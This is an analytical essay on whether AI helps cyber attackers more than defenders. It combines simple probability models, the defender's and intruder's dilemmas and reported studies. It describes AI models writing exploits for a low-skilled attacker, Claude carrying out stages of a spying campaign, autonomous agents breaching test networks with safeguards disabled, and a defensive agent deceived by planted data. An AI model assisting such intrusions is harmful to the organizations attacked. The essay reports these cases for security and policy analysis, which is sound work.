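| **Strategy** | 11 | Faster preparation makes cyberattacks more useful in war | The threat leads organizations to disconnect risky systems |

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense. Some of the 44 effects Lohn lists could help either side, such as AI writing code that is "more or less secure". The effects may not balance, because one large effect could outweigh the other 43. Lohn does not estimate their sizes and calls the assessments preliminary.

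How much a model helps each side depends on how much of that side's work it can speed up. Suppose a model does some tasks ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If those tasks make up 90 percent of an attacker's work, a job that took 100 hours now takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, an uplift of about 5.3. If they make up half of a defender's work, a 100-hour job now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, an uplift of about 1.8. In the earlier example, with m = 1, A = 1 and D = 3, these uplifts would raise the attacker's chance from 25 percent to about 49 percent, although both sides use the same model.

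The shares are invented, and for some contests they could be reversed. The attackers who built Stuxnet needed human spies, whose work a model would hardly have sped up. Defenders also have slow tasks, since installing a patch often takes much longer than writing it. Lohn therefore expects testing patches faster to help defenders more than writing them faster would.

### A contest between copies of one model

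*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking competition with the same model on both sides. In each match, two teams defended identical computers with the same vulnerabilities while trying to break into each other's. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defense, all running Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only a network address. The 23 matches lasted 15 minutes each and provided 46 attempts at each role.

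| What counts as success | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Attack: gain initial access to the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defense: patch at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defense: patch one and keep all services available | 23.9% |
| Defense: patch one, keep all services available and suffer no intrusion | 15.2% |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers when a single patch counted as success, but the difference was not statistically significant under the two stricter standards. Balassone and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favors attackers. The results do count against a large and general advantage for attackers, at least with this model. But 46 attempts could easily be too few to detect a real advantage, and under the strictest standard the attackers' success rate was nearly twice the defenders'.

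The drop from 54.3 to 23.9 percent is more informative. In more than half the attempts where the defending agent patched a flaw, its team failed to keep every service available. Sometimes the cause was an unrelated mistake, such as breaking the settings for remote login. Chismon worries about this kind of damage, and it occurred even though the agents' instructions and scoring system discouraged it. Current models are much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so the percentages are out of date. A similar test with current models would show whether the requirement to keep services running still lowers the defenders' success rate as much.

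### How reliable a model has to be

A simple calculation shows why the same error rate can be acceptable to one side and unacceptable to the other. Suppose that someone lets a model act without checking each action. A correct action gains b, a wrong one costs c, and the model is right with probability r. The average result of an action is

rb − (1 − r)c

This is positive when r is greater than c / (b + c), so delegating pays only above that level of reliability.

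Suppose a correct action is worth 1 to either side. If the attacker loses only 0.1 when an attempt fails, it gains on average by acting whenever its chance of being right is above 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. If the defender loses 50 when it acts wrongly, because it may shut down something that people depend on, the threshold is 50 / 51, or about 98 percent. Nobody has measured these losses, but defensive mistakes can do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries, with no attacker involved.

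With the same invented costs, the average result of an action changes as the model improves:

| Reliability | Attacker's average result | Defender's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | −47.45 |
| 50% | 0.45 | −24.50 |
| 97% | 0.97 | −0.53 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In this example, as reliability steadily improves, it helps attackers first and defenders later. Between 9 and 98 percent reliability, only the attacker benefits from delegating. Above 98 percent, nearly all further gains go to the defender, because the attacker has little left to gain from fewer mistakes.

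The order can change, because on both sides the harm done by an error varies from task to task. An intelligence service that has spent years getting into a network could lose its access through one conspicuous mistake. If such a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a correct action does good, the service needs a reliability of about 95 percent. Defenders have many tasks in which mistakes do little harm. Chismon recommends that they start there, for example by having AI summarize reports of new threats for human analysts. A model that searches code for flaws can also be wrong quite often and still be useful, if somebody checks its findings.

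Defenders can reduce the harm from errors too. If a reviewer stops nine out of ten wrong actions before they take effect, the average harm from an error falls from 50 to 5, and the threshold falls from 98 to 83 percent. The reviewer costs money and slows the response, which is the handicap Chismon describes. Defenders can also test a change on a copy of the system first, or make it easy to undo. The factors in the NCSC's framework for deciding what to automate therefore include an action's reach, impact and reversibility.

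### From occasional success to consistent success

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how much a model's score depends on whether it has to succeed once or every time. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. For 18 models, the paper compares accuracy on a single try with how often the model succeeded at least once in several attempts, and with how often it was right consistently, across both repeated attempts and related prompts.

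The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. Over repeated tries, all five scored 100 percent when one correct answer was enough, but they averaged 85.8 percent when every answer had to be correct. The gap was much larger for weaker models. Across 12 models from three companies, scores ranged from 98.5 to 100 percent by the first measure and from 18.6 to 92.4 percent by the second. Repetition alone explains part of the gap. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time.

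An attacker who can easily retry cares mostly about succeeding once, while a defender whose agent changes live systems needs it to be right almost every time. The weakest of the 12 models was nearly as good as the best at succeeding at least once, but far worse at succeeding consistently. This fits the idea that models become useful for attack before people can trust them to defend systems unsupervised.

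The test doesn't show how large that delay is in computer security. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already gotten wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the errors. They also left out tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, as a security agent would. Their percentages therefore can't be used directly in the threshold formula, but they do show that high accuracy on a single try is weak evidence of the consistency a defender needs.

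Better instruction-following also solves only part of the defender's problem. An attacker can often state the whole goal in a sentence, such as copying a certain file. A defender's instruction to secure the network leaves out most of what matters, including which old program the payroll department can't work without. A model can follow that instruction and still disable the program. To prevent this, the defender has to write down far more about the organization or give the model a way to find those details.

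A defender's model may also be less reliable under attack than in tests, because the attacker chooses some of what it reads. Withers gives the example of a system that isolates part of a network when it detects suspicious activity. An attacker who learns what triggers it could fake that activity and lock the defenders out of their own machines. Defenders could similarly deceive an attacker's agent by planting false information for it to find. This would usually only waste one of the attacker's attempts, but a deceived defensive agent with broad permissions can cause the harm the attacker wanted.

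## How many people are able to attack

A publicly available model could help attackers and defenders equally in every contest and still lead to more attacks, because it may also increase the number of people able to attack. The argument has four steps:

1. Some people want to cause serious harm, or would cause it for money.
2. Most of them never try, because they lack the skill or the money.
3. Steerable models lower that barrier.
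4. Attacks will therefore increase.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) describes a growing gap between skill and ability. Breaking into computers used to require both. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that was bravado, but they were skilled. The "script kiddies" who ran attack tools written by other people needed much less skill, and as the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier argues that AI is speeding this up, since most current models can carry out attacks with very little direction.

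Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in an interview with Computer Weekly (*Ciaran Martin*, 2025). He said hacking has not caused a catastrophe partly because only the most capable actors have had the most dangerous capabilities, and they tend to think about escalation. He expects AI to weaken this protection by making disruption much cheaper and easier.

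### The chance that somebody succeeds

Suppose that n people each attack, that each succeeds with probability p, and that their results are independent. Here p covers everything one attacker tries, including repeated attempts. Each attacker fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the results are:

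| Attackers | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 10 |

The overall risk stays steady only if each attacker's chance of success, p, falls about as fast as the number of attackers, n, rises. If the number of attackers grows from 1,000 to 10,000, each one's chance has to fall from about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 to keep the overall chance at 10 percent. An AI model might instead raise both numbers. With ten times as many attackers, each three times as likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success goes from 10 to 95 percent.

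The chance of at least one success matters most when a single success would be a disaster. For card fraud, the average number of successes matters more, because the losses add up.

The formula assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, which is often wrong. An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay objected that a huge increase in script kiddies would make no difference, because a defense that stops one of them stops them all. In that extreme case, either all the attackers can get in or none can, and the chance that they can is one in 10,000 however many there are.

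When attackers use the same model against the same software, their chances of success are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a shared safeguard stops everyone, and a 10 percent chance that it is faulty and each attacker succeeds one time in 1,000. Each attacker's overall chance is then one in 10,000. With 10,000 attackers, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent, and adding more attackers hardly raises it. If the attackers' chances were independent, it would be about 63 percent. The average number of successes is one either way, but with the shared safeguard there are none if it works and ten on average if it is faulty.

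### When an attack becomes worth launching

The formula doesn't explain where the extra attacks come from. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give an economic explanation, which starts from the rule that criminals launch an attack when its expected return exceeds its cost. If the attack costs C, succeeds with probability p and then pays V, the condition is

pV > C

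A victim is worth attacking if its value to the attacker, V, is greater than C / p, where C is the cost of an attack and p is the probability that it works. If an attack takes $20,000 of an expert's time and works one time in ten, only victims worth more than $200,000 to the attacker are worth attacking. If a model cuts the cost to $500, the threshold falls to $5,000. A small company can then become a target even if its defenses haven't changed.

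Murphy and Stone think a shortage of trained people limited attacks before AI, since plenty of companies were vulnerable. Attacks needed human judgment at many steps, and people with the right skills could often earn a comfortable living in software instead. The threat of prison discouraged others. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken each of these limits. It can do more of the work, coach beginners and remove clues that investigators use, such as malware the same group has used before.

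An earlier case shows how many opportunities criminals used to leave unused. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes two criminals who, in 2016, obtained a program that tested leaked login details and found more than 100,000 that opened companies' private code repositories. They ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites and attacked Uber, which came top. They had used only one other set of login details before their arrest, so nearly all of the working ones went unused.

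A software company with 50 employees faces little risk from expert intruders, even if its defenses are poor, because those intruders have more valuable targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, calls this kind of protection "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*.

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that have depended on this protection. They run old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to adopt standard precautions. Leading-edge organizations, including many of the largest technology companies, treat security as essential to their business and can change their defenses quickly. British government figures that Murphy and Stone cite suggest how common the weaknesses are:

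| Precaution | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| A policy of installing security updates within two weeks | 32% |
| Two-factor authentication | 40% |
| Security training for any staff in the past year | 19% |

A trailing-edge organization can be large. The credit agency Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. One audit found eight deficiencies in how the company managed updates, but Equifax didn't act on the recommendations in time. In 2017, intruders used a flaw that it hadn't patched everywhere and took the records of about 148 million Americans.

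Spending little on security may have been a reasonable gamble for some of these companies. Suppose that $50,000 a year would prevent a breach costing $1 million. The protection isn't worth buying if the yearly chance of a breach is 2 percent, because the expected loss is only $20,000, but it is worth buying at 20 percent, when the expected loss is $200,000. Murphy and Stone point out, however, that companies tend to increase spending only after an attack, and that modernizing their systems can take years. They also warn of a shortage of specialists if many companies look for help at once. That shortage may already have begun. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), Google's John Hultquist reports that some firms that help victims recover are turning cases away for lack of resources.

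Reports from late 2026 suggest that the cost of an additional attack has fallen substantially. International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50, or less than 50 cents per company, though this presumably excludes the hacker's time. According to Sabin, one group used Artex, a free tool that coordinates AI agents, to target more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Some criminals also run these tools on AI accounts they have stolen, so they don't pay for the computing power.

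However, breaking in is only part of the work of a crime. A criminal who can break in easily still has to find something worth stealing, persuade victims to pay and hide the money. The WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and demanded a ransom for each, but Murphy and Stone estimate that victims paid about $250,000 in total, roughly a dollar per computer. WannaCry may be a poor guide to ordinary crime, because its purpose is still unclear. An attack that earns little can still be harmful. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses.

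### Why most people who could attack don't

Many people can already do terrible harm and choose not to. Schneier's examples are doctors, who know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and bridge engineers, who know where to place explosives. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because years of training also teach a moral code. If so, people who get the same abilities from a model will lack the restraint that comes from that training.

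Another reader of the essay suggested that training mostly serves to screen out people who want to hurt others, because they often lack the patience for ten years of study and because teachers fail students who seem dangerous. Perhaps also hardly anyone wants to commit such crimes, trained or not.

The explanations imply different numbers of attackers. Suppose that 100,000 people can carry out some attack, that a model raises this to 10 million, and that one in a million of them is willing. The expected number of people both able and willing to attack rises from 0.1 to 10. If training or filtering explains why so few able people attack, untrained people may be more willing. If one in 100,000 untrained people is willing, the expected number rises to about 100 instead. Rare intent therefore reduces the added danger but doesn't eliminate it, unless the few willing people were already able to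 attack.

That exception is plausible for some violence, because a person who wants to kill can usually find a simpler way than hacking or biology. It is less plausible for crimes committed for money. Murphy and Stone credit well-paid software jobs with drawing skilled people away from crime, but most beginners cannot get those jobs, so they give up less by turning to hacking.

Defenders are also numerous and generally better funded. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. Defenders may not be able to stop the number of capable attackers from growing, but they can lower each attacker's chance of success, and one patch from a software maker can lower it for every attacker at once. This is partly why Ciaran Martin is optimistic. Both sides scan software for flaws, and he expects the benefit to go mainly to those who patch them.

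But defenders don't share a budget, and Murphy and Stone note that their spending is uneven. Trailing-edge organizations are often slow to install patches and often lack the staff they need to adapt network monitoring tools to their own systems. Average security could improve while the organizations with the weakest defenses suffer more attacks.

### When one willing person is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society changes greatly first. His "easy nukes" case is the closest to the argument about the number of actors. It involves a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few individuals could devastate civilization.

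Bostrom assumes a "semi-anarchic default condition," in which governments have limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people have many different motives. He calls the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual."

Suppose one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, is willing to attempt an attack, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 98 percent. The expected harm would fall only if fewer people were willing, each attempt were less likely to succeed, or each success did less damage. Making the other eight billion people more peaceful would not reduce it.

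These figures are invented, and the hypothesis is not a claim that such a technology exists. A single person is enough only if one success would cause immense harm and an individual has a real chance of achieving it. Most hacking and fraud meet neither condition. Emptying one company's account, for example, does not destroy the banking system.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson criticizes the hypothesis, saying he has seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns that planning around very unlikely extremes can lead to bad policy. The first objection is weakened by the fact that a trend in past data could easily miss a new technology, but it is still a good reason to ask for evidence about each technology before accepting drastic remedies.

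Bostrom argues that stabilizing a vulnerable world would take far greater powers of preventive policing and global governance. Those powers could help a government become totalitarian. Resentment of surveillance could also turn more people toward violence, so a measure meant to reduce p might increase n.

### Do novices gain more than experts?

If models mainly help experts, the number of attackers may change little even as their attacks improve. But some evidence from hacking suggests that models now help novices a great deal. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 AI sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from an attacker's server. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and checked whether they worked. His lack of skill still exposed him, because he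 left large gaps in his own security and his logs revealed his identity and location (Fadilpašić, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, 2026).

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examine 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the user's intent and skill, what the model contributed and the possible harm. The share with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. More users with low or moderate skill were asking for help during live intrusions, not just while preparing for them.

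Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The sample is far from representative because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, and better detection may explain some of the increase. Claude also estimated their skill from their prompts, which may understate the skill of experts who write short instructions.

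The highest score went to a group whose spying campaign Anthropic had reported in November 2025. The group used about as many techniques as many medium-risk users, but it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Building such software takes skill, but Sabin describes free tools, available a year later, whose agents need only a target and an objective to plan an attack and adjust it when something fails. Such tools can give people without that skill an advantage that once required an expert group. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar concern among Google's analysts.

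Biology has controlled experiments, but they test people on exercises rather than attacks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on difficult problems solved at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

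Laboratory work produced a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both had internet access, and one could also use leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

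With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out that models helped or hindered people substantially. But people with models got further through most procedures, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

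The results of the two experiments are consistent if lack of knowledge is only one of the obstacles. A model can explain a procedure, but a novice still has to choose materials, handle them without contamination and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences, a failure that current models may have largely overcome. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that physical skill matters than that today's models would help novices as little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several developers had already released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

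Whether novices or experts pose the larger threat depends on how many of each try and how likely they are to succeed, not only on which group gains more from a model. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance at some task from 1 to 4 percent and an expert's from 40 to 60 percent. The novice's chance quadruples, but the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice only three. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts try, expected successes rise from 100 to 400 among novices and from 40 to 60 among experts. If no novice can complete an attack even with a model, the number of novices makes no difference.

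Forecasters seem to expect novice uplift to raise the overall risk less than proportionately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This would be true if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The other three quarters would then come from sources such as trained biologists and laboratory accidents. Neither experiment tested how much trained biologists would gain from a model.

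## Attackers need one success, defenders need full coverage

A hacker who can't get in through a company's website can try its email, its suppliers or a forgotten server, so the company has to protect them all. Defenders must stop every attempt because an attacker needs only one to succeed, a problem security specialists call the defender's dilemma. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 heads of corporate security for *The Defender's Dilemma* and concluded that the interviewees think attackers have the advantage and will keep it. AI agents might make the problem worse, because they can try many ways in for little money.

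The slogan is right about breaking in, but afterward the attacker faces a similar disadvantage, because one detected step can end the attack. Which side's advantage matters more depends on how much the attacker still has to do and on what each side loses when an attempt fails.

### Anderson's two bug hunters

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified the dilemma in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers in Belfast from a British Army computer. Brian's job is to stop him by learning of the computer's bugs first. The computer runs Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes has a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find.

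With a million such bugs, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year. According to Anderson, Brian finds 100,000 bugs, a tenth of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is 10 percent.

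These figures contain an error. At one bug per 1,000 hours, 10 million hours of testing produce about 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total. Brian would need 100 million hours to find roughly 100,000. Correcting the error strengthens Anderson's point, because Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy but has only a 1 percent chance of having found the bug Paddy found. For an even chance, Brian would need about 693 million hours, or 69 years at his current rate.

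The result depends heavily on the assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. Testers usually find the obvious bugs first, so the one bug a part-time tester finds is probably among the easier ones. If Paddy's bug takes an average of 10 million hours of testing to find, instead of a billion, Brian has a 63 percent chance of finding it within a year.

Anderson considers three ways to escape the trap:

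- **Few bugs matter for security.** If only 1 percent do, Paddy needs about 100 volunteers to find one that does. That is still far less effort than Brian's.
- **One fix may remove many bugs.** If half the critical bugs are of one kind, a new compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, might eliminate them all.
- **The critical part of the system can be small.** Testers could then hope to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would build systems this way, because it would make life harder for the developers they want to attract.

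The example also assumes that everyone who could help Brian wants to. Anderson points out that if an American intelligence agency finds a flaw in Windows, it can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for its own successful operations, while its superiors may never learn of foreign operations that used the same flaw.

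### One open door among many

Bugs are only some of the ways into an organization. Its attack surface is all the points at which someone could attack it, including staff passwords, suppliers' connections and badly configured servers. If there are m entry points, and each is open with independent probability q, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − q)^m

The earlier formula for many attackers also applies to entry points. If a company has 100 entry points and each has a 1 percent chance of being open, the chance that an attacker can get in somewhere is about 63 percent. To bring that down to 10 percent, the company would have to reduce the chance at each point to about 0.1 percent. With 1,000 entry points at 1 percent each, at least one is almost certainly open.

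### The intruder's dilemma

In a 2009 blog post, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich described the converse problem. An intruder must avoid detection at every step, because a defender who notices just one sign of the intrusion can start responding. The chance of discovery rises as the intruder moves to more computers.

If an intrusion takes k steps, and each goes unnoticed with independent probability u, the chance that nobody notices any of them is

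u^k

If an intrusion takes ten steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of hiding each one, the whole intrusion goes unnoticed about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it goes unnoticed about 60 percent of the time.

Bejtlich adds the condition that the defender must be able to see what is happening. Security teams often lack that visibility because other departments own the computers. If nobody collects the records or reads them, u is 1, and a long intrusion is as safe for the attacker as a short one. Many of the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe may be close to this position.

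By the two formulas, the attacker finds a way in 63 percent of the time and then stays hidden 11 percent of the time, so a single attempt succeeds about 7 percent of the time. But if an attacker makes 50 attempts and their results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.07)^50, or about 97 percent.

### What happens after a failed attempt

The 97 percent figure assumes that each attempt is independent, as if the company's doors opened and closed at random between attempts. This might describe attempts spread over several years, or attacks on 50 similar companies when breaching any one is enough. It is less accurate for 50 attempts on one company in a week, because if every door happens to be shut that week, which has a 37 percent chance, all 50 will fail.

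Detection can also change what comes next. The defender may find out how the intruder got in and close that entry point, or the police may identify the intruder. With the same figures as before, these differences matter far more than the number of attempts:

| What happens between attempts | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Entry points open and close at random | 97% |
| The same entry points stay open or shut | 63% |
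| They stay the same, but the defender closes each one through which it detects an intruder | 10% |
| They open and close at random, but the first detection stops the attacker for good | 11% |

In the last two cases, making 5,000 attempts would hardly raise the attacker's chance of success. When the defender closes each entry point it learns about, the attacker soon runs out of them. When the first detection ends the attack, the attacker can look for a way in as often as necessary, but gets only one chance to stay hidden once inside.

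Real defenders fall somewhere in between. If each detection has a 10 percent chance of stopping the attacker permanently, and the defender closes no security gaps, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds about 55 percent of the time. Detecting intruders therefore helps a defender little unless it acts on what it detects.

### What the slogan leaves out

In *The worst truism in information security* (2018), software security engineer Alex Gaynor criticizes the defender's dilemma for making any defense short of perfect look worthless. The slogan implies that an attacker who gets in has won, that attackers lose nothing by trying, and that one breach is as bad as a hundred.

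An attacker who takes over one computer, such as a receptionist's, usually has to go further, because what they want is probably stored elsewhere. Libicki and colleagues observe that many attacks, especially those by persistent and well-equipped groups, begin with a break-in to an ordinary user's computer and then move through the network. Layered defense adds obstacles to that movement. One of Gaynor's examples is sandboxing, which runs a program with so few permissions that an attacker who takes it over may need a second vulnerability to reach anything valuable. If the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting in and an independent 20 percent chance of finding that second vulnerability, the chance of doing both is only 13 percent. Layers help less when one mistake defeats several of them, as when the same administrator's password works everywhere.

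Attackers have to recover the money they spend on attempts. Gaynor argues that defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting a vulnerability undetected costs more than the assets are worth. This is the condition pV > C again, and it means defenders can do more than remove vulnerabilities. They can make the assets less valuable to an attacker, for example by storing passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. They can also monitor their networks, which forces intruders to spend more time and skill on hiding.

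This reasoning can mislead a defender that misjudges its enemy. Gaynor warns that a company prepared for script kiddies will fare badly if Russian military intelligence attacks it. Libicki and colleagues similarly think a system has to be nearly impenetrable to keep out a determined state intelligence service. V is so large for such an attacker that making attempts more expensive may not deter it.

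The damage from a breach also varies. This matters because, according to Libicki and colleagues, a security program should minimize the sum of what an organization spends on security and what it expects to lose. In an invented example, a company has a 60 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million, so its expected loss is $600,000. Better locks costing $200,000 would halve the chance of a breach, bringing the total to $500,000. Dividing the network into sections and keeping good backups would cost $50,000. This wouldn't prevent any breaches, but it would cut the damage from each to $300,000, bringing the total to $230,000. Adding the locks would then raise the total to $340,000.

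Containment and recovery work best when the owner can undo the harm. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but the British Army can't make Paddy forget the informers' names after he steals them. The slogan fits this kind of target because the defender can't recover from even one successful attack. Discovering the intruder helps only before the theft. If Paddy can copy the list at the third step of a ten-step intrusion, his chance of staying hidden long enough is 51 percent, compared with 11 percent if he has to complete all ten steps. An organization with a secret like this should therefore put as many obstacles as possible in front of it, or keep it off the network altogether.

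### Tests of AI agents on multi-step attacks

To exploit these openings, AI agents must first be able to complete a long attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model also finished a range based on industrial control systems.

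AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
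| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| **Industrial control range** | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate at each step from about 96.3 percent to 98.4 percent would double the chance of finishing all of them, from 30 percent to 60 percent.

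AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that an agent's progress rises log-linearly with the computing power it uses, so each doubling adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by paying for a longer run.

The Zero Energy result shows that models can now find their own way through a fairly well-secured network, but it provides little evidence about the intruder's dilemma. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security staff and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an incident. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so one mistake defeated a layer of defense.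 Even so, the models started with no login details, and AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what they can do.

Tests that include some resistance have produced lower scores, though with older or different models. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a foothold in simulated company networks, some of which contained antivirus software, monitoring and honeypots (decoys that only an intruder would have reason to touch). The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks. Agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past a computer's defenses, but they also set off honeypots and left warning signs. GPT-5.5 is several releases behind the models that solved Zero Energy, so its score is a poor guide to what current models would achieve. The test is more useful as evidence that completing an attack and hiding it are different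 skills.

The attacker's knowledge of the network also affects its chance of success. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested models on 1,148 simulated networks. The best performer, Kimi-K3, reached its final objective 55.7 percent of the time when it had the most information about the task and 15.4 percent when it had the least. Surrounding the targets with many other machines lowered success rates by about ten percentage points and made the models put much more effort into exploring. Defenders may gain by keeping the layout of their networks secret, although a model that can explore with little effort will recover some of that information.

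### What cheap retries and long-running agents change

AI agents most obviously make attempts cheaper. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 50 attempts would cost $8,400. An attacker whose attempts each have an independent 7 percent chance of success would need about 15 on average to succeed once, at a total cost of roughly $2,500.

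Attack attempts aren't necessarily independent, even at low prices, because both sides can learn from a failure. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's NCSC, current attack tools learn from their failures instantly. This makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, unless the defender has used the same failure to close the entry point. The defender has to do so quickly, because an agent may try again within minutes.

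Agents also search more of the attack surface. A human intruder might examine a few of a company's 100 entry points and give up, missing any opening among the rest. The NCSC describes the new tools as exhaustive and warns that they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If each entry point has an independent 1 percent chance of being open, an attacker who examines five has about a 5 percent chance of finding an opening, while one who examines all 100 has about a 63 percent chance.

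But defenders can search too, and they can lower q by fixing what they find. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff had models attack a test copy of the institute's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers fixed the problem, which they thought a routine review would probably have missed.

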